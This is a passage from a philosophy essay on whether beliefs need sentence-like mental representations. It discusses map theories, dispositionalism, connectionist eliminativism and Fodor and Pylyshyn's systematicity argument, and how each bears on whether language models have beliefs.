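Logically complex beliefs are therefore the main difficulty. No ordinary map shows that if the terrier is out, the cat is in. A map theorist could use several maps, one for each situation that the belief allows. Ana's belief excludes only one of the four possible combinations, the one with both animals out, so three maps would do. But the number grows quickly, since twenty independent yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. Something in Ana's mind would also have to treat the maps as alternatives, which is the function of "or" in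 a sentence.

Contradictory beliefs raise a similar problem. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum repeat an example in which Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. No single accurate drawing could show all three, so he would have needed at least two maps that he failed to compare.

Many cognitive scientists accept several kinds of representation, and Fodor himself thought that mental images might exist alongside inner sentences. If some beliefs are maps, not all beliefs have to be sentence-like, though those that contain an "if" or an "or" still could have to be.

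Chalmers counts map-like states among his generalized propositional attitudes. The content of such an attitude need not be structured like a sentence. It can be a spatial layout, as when a mouse represents the places around it, or a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be if the representation is accurate. The attitude need not be exactly belief or desire either. Chalmers thinks researchers may have to devise more precise categories for AI systems, and points out that they already speak of a system's models and goals. These terms let them describe what a system represents and pursues without settling whether it has a mind.

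Generalized attitudes are such a broad category that a thermostat probably has them, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. Showing that a language model has generalized attitudes therefore wouldn't answer a critic who denies that it has beliefs. Chalmers acknowledges that defining the conditions for these attitudes and their role in explaining action will take work.

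### What these accounts gain from the parity argument

None of these accounts depends on the parity argument. If scientists found inner sentences in every human brain, the alien would still seem to have a belief about the beer, and Dennett's method would still predict what Ana does. If the parity argument succeeded, it would give us a reason to think that some such account must be right, because people would have beliefs without sentence-like vehicles. But it would give us no reason to prefer one account to another, because a distributed code might carry a map or something with no parts at all. Map theorists therefore need evidence of their own, such as the behavioural and neural evidence that rats navigate by cognitive maps.

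Another of Schwitzgebel's arguments is closer to the parity argument. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* he guesses that the idea of storing and retrieving "there's beer in the fridge" grossly simplifies something far more complicated, which he compares to the almost uninterpretable insides of deep-learning systems. He allows that a complex distributed process might count as storing a representation, but thinks his opponents then face a dilemma. They can say that a representation is present whenever someone has the right dispositions, in which case their view differs from his only in name, or they can say something specific about how the mind must work and risk being wrong about people.

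Anyone who uses the sentential requirement against machines faces the same dilemma. If Ana counts as having an inner sentence simply because she acts like a believer, a machine with the same dispositions would count as having one too. A stricter definition of an inner sentence could exclude the machine, but then someone has to check whether Ana satisfies it.

Schwitzgebel accepts that discoveries about the brain could bear on his view. In the comments under his post, he grants that if Mandelbaum's account of the mind's architecture were perfect, scientists would have stronger reasons to use "belief" for the stored representations. This would weaken his case for defining belief by dispositions, though he thinks the case might survive.

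### How a belief causes an action

The most serious objection to the dispositional account is that it can't explain how beliefs cause behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that a glass does not break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Likewise, they argue, a disposition to shut the door has no effect until a mental event, such as the activation of a representation, triggers it.

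A dispositionalist could answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if this is a brain state, the cause would be an enormous list of different states with no reliable effects in common, because no single kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief. If it is a psychological state, they argue, it is presumably a representation, and the explanation is then the one their own theory gives. Schwitzgebel can't easily say that beliefs cause nothing, because he accepts that people use them as premises, and drawing a conclusion from a premise is a causal process.

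The objection about brain states seems weaker than its proponents suggest. Inner sentences would also need a physical form in the brain, and that form might differ from person to person. If they can still have regular effects because of their role in a computation, it isn't clear why the states underlying a disposition could not.

The objection about representations is harder to answer. A dispositionalist can accept that a stored representation explains why Ana shuts the door, and still hold that her dispositions make her a believer. But then something other than her belief causes her to shut the door. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a theory of belief should identify belief with whatever causes the behavior.

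This would still not show that beliefs are sentences, since a map could cause behaviour too. To show that they are, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely partly on a card-sorting task that Jerome Bruner and colleagues described in 1956. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of people's beliefs about the task. On their view, the second group's belief contained negations, so on seeing a spade they had to work out that it was not a diamond and not a heart.

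This is good evidence that the form of a representation can affect behaviour. It is also a problem for the idea that contents are sets of possible worlds, because the two beliefs about the task would be true in all the same worlds. But the participants received their instructions in words, so the result may be better evidence about thinking in language than about what Ana believes when she watches the terrier.

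Representational theories have trouble with causes too. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, asks which representation is supposed to cause a given action. Ana believes that the terrier is out, that the neighbour's dog is loose, and that there is an animal by the gate that chases cats. It seems odd to insist that exactly one of these beliefs moved her to shut the door. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat the related question of which beliefs a person has stored as one for experiments. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which requires an inference. They concede that reaction times alone can't settle the matter, since retrieving an old password may take longer than making an easy inference.

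Dispositional explanations do tell us something, however. If Ana shut the door because she believed the terrier was out, she would probably have left it open if she had thought the dog was indoors. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that personality traits explain behaviour in this limited way, as when someone has no credit card debt because they are conscientious. But the dispositional account doesn't explain why Ana's dispositions occur together, such as her disposition to shut the door and her disposition to be surprised if she finds the terrier asleep in its basket. A single inner state that affects both her actions and her expectations would explain this, whether it was a sentence, a map or a distributed pattern with no sentence-like parts.

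## Eliminativism: keeping the requirement and giving up belief

Eliminativists doubt that people have the inner states that everyday talk of belief describes. The best-known, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, treat talk of beliefs and desires as a theory about why people act, known as folk psychology. They expect neuroscience to explain the same behaviour in different terms. Paul Churchland, quoted in Clark's *Dealing in Futures*, argues that neuroscience is unlikely to find "sentences in the head" or anything else that corresponds to individual beliefs and desires. He concludes that folk psychology is false and "its ontology is chimerical", meaning that the things it describes are imaginary. On this view, Ana's brain turns patterns of activity into further patterns, and eventually into the movement that shuts the door, but she has no belief that the terrier is out.

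The most widely debated argument from distributed coding to eliminativism is in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They defend only the conditional claim that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to say whether memory does work that way.

### Beliefs as separate causes

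Ramsey and colleagues begin with an assumption they find in everyday talk, which they call propositional modularity. On this assumption, each belief is a discrete state with its own content and its own role in causing behaviour and further beliefs. For instance, when Henry wakes from a nap, he may have forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. But Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that losing one belief also means losing a few closely related ones, such as Henry's belief that the keys are somewhere cold.

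Another example concerns action. Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes is there. When she goes to the office, common sense says she could have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day. That explanation seems to need two separate states, only one of which caused her to go.

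Propositional modularity requires less of a believer than Fodor's theory, which requires sentence-like inner states. A brain with one dedicated cell for each belief would be modular without containing anything like a sentence. Ramsey and colleagues count several kinds of memory model as modular, including both stored sentences and diagrams of labelled nodes and links. Their argument against belief is that the network has no separate state for each belief, whether or not its states have grammar.

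### A network trained on sixteen statements

Ramsey and colleagues illustrated memory without modularity by building a network, called Network A, that sorts statements about animals into true and false. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output unit. Each statement enters as sixteen ones and zeros. The first eight represent the animal, and the last eight represent the feature attributed to it.

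| Statement | Animal | Feature | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

They trained Network A on ten true statements and six false ones by backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the connection weights to reduce errors in the output. It also adjusts each unit's bias, a number that makes the unit easier or harder to activate. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

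If each unit in Network A connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, there are 64 connections leading into the hidden units and four leading out of them. "Dogs have fur" turns on eight input units, so its effect passes through 32 of the 64. "Cats have fur" uses 24 of those 32, because the two statements have six active input units in common. The remaining eight connections come from two units that are on only for statements about dogs. Every other statement about dogs uses those eight too, so no connection is used for "dogs have fur" alone.

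This sharing also lets the network classify statements it wasn't trained on. Ramsey and colleagues never trained it on "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales", but it classified the first as true and the second as false, so it does not simply store a list of the sixteen statements.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a diagram of labelled nodes, adding a fact means adding one identifiable node and its links. When Ramsey and colleagues compared the weights of the two networks, they found many differences scattered throughout and no group of weights they could identify as the new belief. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained separately on the very same statements could also differ throughout. Training Network A a little further on "Fish have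 eggs" would have been a better test of what one added belief changes. The count of shared connections supports the same conclusion without depending on this comparison.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of Network A is the belief that dogs have fur. Whenever the network classifies a statement, many weights act together, and each carries information about many statements. They think it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur, rather than the information that cats have paws, helped produce a given output. The corresponding question about Alice seemed to have an answer.

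They also argue that psychologists' law-like generalisations about people who believe that dogs have fur are reasonable only if those people have something psychological in common. Networks A and B both store this information, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues find no feature of the units and weights that all these networks share. They call the class of such networks "a chaotically disjunctive set".

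### Looking for the missing belief

The belief may be present in the network but hard to see. A word processor can scatter one sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody inspecting the memory could locate it, yet an expert could delete it without changing any other sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admit that such a hidden code in their network would seriously undermine their argument, but they reply that critics must show that the code is likely, not just possible.

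Some critics suggested that the network's beliefs are patterns of activity in its hidden units. When "Dogs have fur" enters Network A, those units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each statement produces its own pattern. But the pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement, so it could at best be an occurrent belief. Other critics therefore identified the stored belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that this disposition lasts. But they see no way for one disposition to be active while another is idle, because the same weights underlie all of them.

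Clark and Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who develops connectionist models, looked for belief at a higher level of description. Smolensky (1988) proposed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than everyday concepts. If so, beliefs would appear only in larger patterns. One way to find such patterns is cluster analysis, in which a researcher records the hidden units' activity for many inputs and groups similar records together. Thornton (1994) explains in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* that such analyses once seemed to link the level of symbols with the level of units.

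Stich and Warfield wrote a joint reply to Clark and Smolensky, but the 1990 paper already contains an answer to the proposal about clusters. A cluster is a group of activity patterns, and these do not last, so clusters have the same problem. A higher-level description of the weights would avoid that problem. One such description covers every possible setting of the weights and biases that gives an output above 0.9 for "Dogs have fur". Networks A and B both have settings in this class, so they share a property after all. But the property is just the disposition to classify the statement as true, described in terms of weights. It doesn't explain how the belief that dogs have fur could act separately from other beliefs.

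Egan objects to the demand that a belief be a unit in the lower-level theory. She argues that the gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the disease even if the complex structure that makes up the gene is not a category in biochemistry. The example fits her point poorly, because the sickle-cell mutation changes a single letter of DNA, but her principle is sound. A bank run can ruin a bank, although physics has no category of bank runs. So beliefs could be real causes without being units in a theory of networks, but we still need to know how two beliefs that share all their connections could have different effects.

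### Which belief did the work

Clark proposed a test that does not refer to the network's parts. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), replied with a case in which either of two beliefs would have been enough to lead someone to the same conclusion. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Even if only the belief about the train led him to this conclusion, without it he might have remembered that the hotel was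 closed and concluded the same thing. Clark's test therefore wrongly implies that the belief about the train did nothing.

Stich is right that the test fails, but it fails in the same way for causes that have nothing to do with belief. If Ana's stone breaks a window just before her neighbour's stone would have, the window would still have broken without hers. We know that hers broke it because we can trace its path. To know which belief led Clouseau to act, we would have to trace what happened in his brain.

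Occurrent beliefs may make this possible. Egan sees no reason why stored and occurrent beliefs must have the same kind of vehicle, so occurrent ones could be patterns of activity, as Chalmers proposed for language models. If a pattern for the cancelled train came before Clouseau's conclusion and no pattern for the hotel did, he reasoned from the belief about the train. Network A could never show such a difference, because it takes in one statement, produces one number and stops. It has no sequence of thoughts in which one belief could occur without the other. This reply does not cover a stored belief that influences someone without becoming active, but it covers the cases in which people are most confident about their reasons.

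Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, objected to a different part of the argument. They took it to depend on the assumption that when the connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in those connections is active too, and they built a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, a single representation can be added to this network or deleted from it, even though it is spread over the network.

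An even smaller example, not theirs, shows how this can happen. A network has two input units, one output unit and two weights. Its output is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. The inputs (1, 1) represent the question of whether dogs have fur, and (1, −1) the question of whether fish do. With both weights at 0.5, the output is 1 (yes) for dogs and 0 (no) for fish. If the weights change to 1 and 0, the output for dogs is still 1, but the output for fish becomes 1 too. Only the answer about fish changes, even though both weights change and the network uses both to compute each answer.

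It works because the answer about dogs depends on the sum of the weights and the answer about fish depends on their difference, and either can change while the other stays the same. A defender of the original argument can reply that this network is not truly distributed, since the sum stands for one fact and the difference for the other. That is fair, but it means that a code can look distributed unit by unit and still be separable. Finding that each neuron or connection takes part in many beliefs is therefore not enough to establish that a brain lacks separate ones. The example is also limited, because two weights can keep only two such answers independent, and Network A's inputs overlap heavily, so training on one statement tends to affect others.

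Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any problem with explaining what a network does by citing particular information stored in it comes from superposition, the storing of many items in the same connections. Spreading one item over many connections does not cause this problem, as the scattered sentence in the word processor shows.

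### From the network to the brain

The argument applies to Ana only if the connections that store her beliefs are superposed in a way that makes the beliefs inseparable. Ramsey and colleagues also require that the network model thinking itself, not just the machinery on which some more conventional psychological process runs.

If someone tells Henry once that the keys are in the refrigerator, he will remember it, whereas a network like Network A would need extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues mention this objection but say they need not answer it, because their claim is conditional and can be true even if its "if" clause is false. This defence of their paper is correct, but an eliminativist who wants to conclude that people have no beliefs needs the "if" clause to be true, and one-shot learning is evidence against it, at least for networks as simple as theirs.

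Clark points out that injuries to particular brain areas can leave people with isolated and often strange deficits, so the brain is not a single undivided store. But the abilities that injuries separate don't match everyday categories. Clark expects that knowing what a mine looks like, for example, draws on many specialised networks, none of which represents anything as familiar as a mine. He does not think this threatens belief because, much like Schwitzgebel, he thinks statements about what someone believes describe the skills of the whole person.

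### Phlogiston and the planets

If brains turned out to work like Network A, folk psychology would be wrong about something, but that alone would not show that there are no beliefs. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and later chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, yet nobody thinks Copernicus showed that Ptolemy's planets did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues accept that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. They think networks like theirs are so unlike the everyday picture that, if brains work this way, we should conclude that beliefs do not exist either, and they call this a judgment call.

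A year later Stich no longer trusted that judgment. The philosopher William Lycan had argued that "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information, whatever science discovers about it, so common sense could be wrong about much of its nature. Stich and his co-authors had objected in 1990 that by this reasoning phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it is oxygen and that earlier chemists misdescribed it. Stich now thought that when a theory is seriously mistaken, there is generally no fact about whether its terms refer to anything. If folk psychology is as wrong as eliminativists say, the claim that beliefs don't exist would then be neither true nor false.

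Egan denies that folk psychology is mistaken. By the age of six or seven, children can explain what other people do by their beliefs and desires, and she finds no evidence that children or adults share any view about how the mind's machinery works. On her account, belief requires only inner states with content that cause behaviour in the usual ways. This still excludes some things that act like believers, such as a robot whose every movement Martians direct by remote control. The evidence about children is less decisive than she suggests, since what people say can have consequences they have never considered. What we say about Alice implies that her inner workings let one reason act without the other. But the two-weight example shows that a mechanism can keep two items independent without giving each its own parts.

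A further argument, which Egan attributes to Martin Davies, comes closer to requiring sentence-like states. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can conclude that each is unmarried, and both conclusions rely on the same grasp of what a bachelor is. Davies takes this to require a single inner state used in both inferences. Distributed networks typically have no such state, because the pattern for a concept varies with its context, so Davies concludes that if human minds are networks of this kind, we are not believers. Egan answers that when we ascribe beliefs in the ordinary way, we credit people with one ability here without assuming any particular mechanism for it.

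Eliminativists have a good reply to the claim that Ana obviously has beliefs. We observe that she shuts the door, says that the terrier is out, and is surprised to find it asleep in its basket. Eliminativists accept this and deny only that a belief explains it. But if we are certain only of what Ana does, says and feels, that certainty does not support the idea that belief requires a discrete state for each proposition, let alone a sentence. Most philosophers would rather revise that requirement than conclude that Ana has never believed anything. Those who are sure of both belief and modularity can instead conclude that human memory does not work like Network A, which is why Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome their argument.

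## The first language-of-thought reply: neural coding is only implementation

Defenders of the language of thought can keep both the sentential requirement and Ana's beliefs if they reject premise 3, the claim that distributed codes are not sentence-like vehicles. They can say, for example, that neurons relate to thoughts roughly as transistors relate to a document in a word processor. The document contains letters even though nobody would find them by examining a single transistor. On this reply, a neuroscientist who discovers that Ana's belief consists of activity in thousands of cells has learned what her mental sentence is built from, but hasn't shown that there is no sentence.

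In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought requires symbols with parts and that a network of neurons could implement them. If the first claim is right, premise 3 is false of people. If only the second is right, premise 3 might still be true, but distributed coding gives us no reason to believe it.

### Two ways to infer A from A and B

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines. One is a network in which activating a node labelled "A&B" activates another labelled "A". The other has a tape and a rule to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape. Both machines get from "A and B" to "A".

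On the tape, the expression for A is literally a part of the expression for A&B, and the same rule works on every expression of that form, however long. In the network, the "A" node is not part of the "A&B" node. The label "A&B" has parts, but it only helps people read the diagram, and the network would work the same way without it. Each node could also be a pattern over a cluster of units instead of a single unit, and the pattern for A&B could still lack a part that means A.

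A system is Classical in their sense if its complex representations get their meaning from their parts and how those parts are arranged, and its processes respond to that arrangement. This definition doesn't mention digits, although Piccinini thinks digital encoding was so central to the tradition that its defenders usually left it unstated.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also require the structure to be physically real. Let F(P) be the brain state that encodes P. Then some physical relation R must exist such that, for any P and Q,

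F(P&Q) = R(F(P), F(Q)).

The brain state for "(A and B) and C" would use R twice, once to join A to B and once to join the result to C. R could be closeness in space or perhaps a relation of timing. But it must be the same relation, or one that works in the same way, each time, and these physical facts must cause the system to behave as it does.

### Why thought seems to need parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case for such structure in people starts with productivity, our apparently unlimited ability to form new thoughts from a limited stock of parts. Two leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, doubted that people have this ability, because almost nobody can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. They thought the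 first sentence is hard because it overloads memory. But they knew that a critic could refuse to infer an unlimited ability from limited performance, so they put more weight on systematicity.

They ask us to imagine learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language in this way. They argue that we also don't find people who can think that John loves the girl but can't think that the girl loves John. Shared parts would explain why the two abilities go together, which would be a mystery if each thought were a single unstructured item.

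They bet that experiments would show the same of animals. They think it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

Inference is systematic too. People who conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will draw the same conclusion when the sentence names three people or four. A network with a separate node for each premise might draw it from two names and from four but not from three, or only from premises it had acquired at a certain time.

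A designer could avoid these gaps by adding a "cats chase dogs" node to every network that has a "dogs chase cats" node. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is possible, but think it doesn't explain why nature produces only systematic minds. The only mechanism they knew of that would guarantee systematic minds combines representations that have parts with processes that respond to those parts.

They also considered whether a network could do without such parts by having units for things in particular roles. "Dogs chase cats" would activate three units, for dogs as agent, chasing, and cats as the animal acted on. This fails when the network must represent two events. "Dogs chase cats and foxes hunt mice" activates the same six units as "dogs chase mice and foxes hunt cats". More specific units, such as one for dogs-as-chasers-of-cats, would separate the two thoughts. But with 1,000 nouns and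 100 verbs, a unit for each combination of agent, action and thing acted on would require 100 million units, while a system that combined words would need only 1,100. If the specific units were themselves made of reusable parts, the network would have the structure it was meant to avoid.

This argument is strong against networks that have one unstructured node, or one unstructured pattern, for each thought. It is weaker against networks in general, because it assumes that nothing else could explain systematicity. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations in networks, so the two camps could not mainly be disagreeing about structure. But such networks might merely implement a language of thought, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma still applies. *Systematicity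 redux* counts that dilemma among their main challenges to connectionists. Whether some networks offer a real alternative depends on the details of their design.

The parity argument depends less on which side of the dilemma networks fall on. If a network can implement a language of thought, presumably a brain can too.

### Neurons as building material

Fodor and Pylyshyn count a level of description as cognitive if the states described at that level represent things in the world. Ana's representations of dogs and cats belong to this level. If a single cell represents nothing by itself, a description of how it excites its neighbours belongs to a lower one. Her neurons could form a network of the kind connectionists describe while the representations they realise behave like symbols. Rumelhart and McClelland accepted the general possibility. They wrote that simple threshold units, which switch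 on when their total input is high enough, could carry out all the operations a Turing machine needs, though a real brain would run out of memory. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer that manipulates symbols.)

Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest checking whether a supposed difference between brains and symbol systems really concerns symbols by asking whether the same thing is true of the circuits in an ordinary computer. Their example was the VAX, a widely used machine of the time. A VAX processes symbols, yet electrical activity goes on throughout almost all of it at once, just as brains are said to work in parallel. It also fits the description of brains as networks in which excitation spreads until some element crosses a threshold.

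They make the same point about distributed storage. A symbol system could use memory registers that spread their contents over physical space, as some optical storage does. This is their reply to the argument that the brain can't store symbols because damage to a small area seldom removes one memory and leaves everything else intact. Symbols that are adjacent in an expression don't have to be adjacent in the machine, and a simple symbol may even take up more space than a complex expression that contains it.

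On this view, the parity argument mixes two levels of description, because premise 2 is about cells and premise 3 is about representations. Even if no single cell in Ana's brain means dogs, a pattern across many cells might, as in the four-neuron code.

Distributed coding also doesn't show that her thought has parts, so the evidence in premise 2 is neutral on whether it does. A pattern over a thousand cells has a thousand parts in one sense, but those parts need not mean anything by themselves. Fodor and Pylyshyn warn connectionists against mistaking such parts for constituents. The warning also applies to anyone who hopes to find mental sentences just by showing that neural patterns are complicated.

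### A sentence stored as two shares

A system can spread a symbol out without losing it. Suppose a machine records which animals chase which. It writes dogs as 10, cats as 11 and mice as 00, and always puts the chaser first, so "Dogs chase cats" is 1011.

Instead of storing 1011, the machine stores two strings called shares, 0110 and 1101, in different places. To recover the record, it compares the shares bit by bit using exclusive-or, which gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. The first bits are 0 and 1, so the result begins with 1. The second bits are both 1, so the next digit is 0. The bits in each of the last two pairs differ, so the last two digits are 1s and the result is 1011.

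| One share | Other share | Result of exclusive-or | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 1101 | 1011 | dogs chase cats |
| 0110 | 1010 | 1100 | cats chase mice |
| 1001 | 0111 | 1110 | cats chase dogs |

Neither share in the top row contains the string 1011. An investigator who looked only at 1101 might even think it was about cats chasing something, because it starts with the code for cats. The share 0110 also appears in the second row, where it helps store a different record. Changing 0110 would therefore damage two records, much as a change to one neuron in a distributed code affects many items.

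The machine can also exchange the chaser and the chased without putting the sentence back together. It swaps the two halves of 0110 to get 1001, and the two halves of 1101 to get 0111. These are the shares in the bottom row, and together they give "cats chase dogs".

The example works only if some component of the machine combines the shares. For any four-bit string, there is a second share that combines with 0110 to produce it. If no component combined the shares, an observer could claim that 0110 was half of any of the sixteen strings, and nothing would make one claim better than another. The machine's record counts as "dogs chase cats" because what the machine does later depends on the combined string. For example, when someone asks which animal does the chasing, it answers "dogs". This dependence satisfies the requirement that structure affect what the system does.

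So physical spread does not rule out discrete symbols, and the inference from premise 2 to premise 3 fails even if "sentence-like" means made of digital symbols. But the shares are already rows of ones and zeros, so the example doesn't show whether graded neural activity could carry digital symbols. We also supplied a reader for them. Ramsey and colleagues replied that critics who proposed a hidden code in their network had to show it was likely, and anyone who proposes one in the brain must do the same.

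### Why hardware still matters

Piccinini thinks this reply dismisses neuroscience too quickly. It divides the study of the mind into two levels, one for symbols and rules and the other for their physical implementation, and assigns everything neuroscientists discover to the implementation level. He argues that this leaves out the computational architecture, meaning the components that store and process representations and how they are organised.

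When a computer multiplies two numbers, multiplication is the computation, and working out partial products and adding them up is the algorithm. The architecture includes a processor and a memory, and the hardware is the microchip. Each of these restricts the others. Engineers have used vacuum tubes, electrical relays and integrated circuits to build logic gates, the components that carry out operations such as "and" and "or" on digits. But a device in which nothing acts as a logic gate can't run a digital program, whatever it is made of. Likewise, if nothing in the brain can do what a symbol system's components must do, the brain doesn't run a symbol system.

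The two-share machine, for example, needs a component that performs exclusive-or to combine its shares. A technician who searched the whole machine without finding one would have good evidence that it wasn't combining them. Studying how a brain is built can therefore show whether it has symbols, and not just what they are made of.

Piccinini also rejects the inference from systematicity to digital symbols. The inference is that the mind is probably Classical, because a Classical system can explain systematicity and some particular kind of network can't. But another kind of network might explain it. A brain is finite, and many different finite devices, some digital and some not, could produce the same behaviour. In his view, we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them is in someone's head.

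A defender might answer that systematicity belongs to an idealised human ability, one not limited by our small memories, and that this ability matches that of a universal computer, which can carry out any program. Piccinini grants that people can follow any instructions they can remember. But he points out that a universal computer needs enough memory and the ability to store and follow instructions. It doesn't need digital instructions or a memory separate from the processor.

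This seems right about digital symbols, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that thoughts have parts. Systematicity is better evidence for reusable parts than for any particular way of encoding them, and Piccinini accepts language-like representations in thinking that involves natural language. A defender of the sentential requirement who asks only for reusable parts can agree with most of what he says about architecture.

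### Could the brain run a virtual machine?

Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's report raised almost the same objection, that the graded processes neuroscientists observe in the brain might implement a symbol system, much as one computational system can implement another. A modern laptop, for example, can imitate an old games console closely enough to run its games. The console is then a virtual machine, which exists as a pattern of activity in the laptop. One reader granted that neurons are messy, graded and partly random, but suggested that the organised activity of very large populations of them might still behave like a system that processes discrete symbols by rules, so that its states match those of a Turing machine.

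Piccinini answers that a virtual machine consists of data and instructions in a digital computer's memory, and the execution of those instructions. To run one, a system must encode it digitally, store it in memory locations separate from the processors, give those locations addresses and track which ones it needs at each step. Whether the brain has this architecture is the point in dispute, so he thinks the objection assumes what it needs to prove.

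This answers the laptop comparison well, because a laptop can imitate a console only because it is already a digital computer. But it doesn't answer the looser claim about populations of neurons. That claim requires only that large groups of neurons act as the parts of a symbol system, not that the brain store a description of such a system and carry it out.

Digital hardware implements discrete symbols in a graded medium. The voltage in a circuit varies continuously. In one common family of chips, a component treats an input below 0.8 volts as a 0 and an input above 2 volts as a 1, and the designers make sure voltages don't linger in between. The components are digital because of how they respond to voltage.

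A group of neurons could do something similar. Suppose the group's activity can be any number from 0 to 1, and connections within the group turn an activity of *x* into 3*x*² − 2*x*³ at each step. An activity of 0.6 rises to 0.648, then to about 0.716, and continues towards 1, while an activity of 0.4 falls to 0.352, then to about 0.284, and continues towards 0. After enough steps, the group will send other groups a value close to 0 or 1 from almost any starting point, even though every process involved is graded.

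The group would then have the reliably distinguishable states that Piccinini requires of digits. The weakest version of the Classical hypothesis he describes needs neither a separate memory nor stored programs, so the brain's lack of memory addresses can't refute it.

Besides two stable levels of activity, even the looser claim requires states that combine in a definite order and processes that respond to that order when they act on those states. Someone with enough freedom to choose labels after the fact could match the states of almost anything, even a river, to a series of symbols, so the labels count only if they capture what causes the system's behavior.

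In principle, an experimenter could test this by making small changes to a group's activity, only some of which push it across the supposed boundary between two symbols. If the person's conclusions change only when the activity crosses the boundary, the symbols play some part in the reasoning. If every small change has a proportionate effect on what the person concludes, the graded values matter and the symbols are at best an approximation. The looser claim is therefore partly a claim about neurons, as Piccinini insists, and he thinks that what we know about spikes, the electrical pulses neurons send, counts against it. The readers have shown that population states could map onto discrete symbols, but they offer no evidence that those in human brains do.

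### The same reply applied to language models

The implementation reply defeats the strong parity argument as given earlier, because distributed coding doesn't establish premise 3. Ana may still turn out to have no mental sentences, in which case better evidence could support the argument's conclusion.

Someone who defends Ana's mental sentences in this way has to be equally cautious about machines. If distributed coding doesn't settle whether she has mental sentences, it doesn't settle whether a language model has them either. The implementation reply therefore supports the weak parity argument.

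Unlike the brain, the model runs on digital chips, but this doesn't show that it has mental sentences. The chips' digital symbols encode numbers, such as a node's activation of 0.37, and don't mean dogs or cats. A weather simulation runs on the same kind of chip, and nobody concludes that it has a language of thought. The distinction between levels applies here just as it does to the brain, where graded neurons don't show that mental sentences are absent.

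Piccinini classifies language models as Nonclassical. He says they encode information as values on continuous scales and capture statistical patterns in language instead of explicitly encoding its grammar. He thinks their skill with language refutes the idea that only a Classical system can process it. But his readers' objection about brains can also be raised about language models, because training might have produced a network whose graded activations implement symbols. To rule that out, researchers would have to examine how the activations combine and what effects they have, as they would with a brain.

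Fodor and Pylyshyn's other argument creates a further difficulty for critics of machine belief. If systematic thinking is good evidence of inner sentences in people, then equally systematic performance by a language model would seem to be evidence of inner sentences in the model. A critic could say that a model might perform this well only because it has read so many sentences, including plenty in which dogs chase cats and plenty in which cats chase dogs. That may be true, but it would mean that systematic behaviour can have a cause other than inner sentences, which weakens the case for inner sentences in people. The critic could reply that children become systematic after hearing far less language than a model reads, so this explanation is less plausible for them. That would be a reasonable ground for treating the two cases differently, but it concerns how people and models learn, not distributed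 coding.

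## The second language-of-thought reply: human thinking shows sentence-like structure

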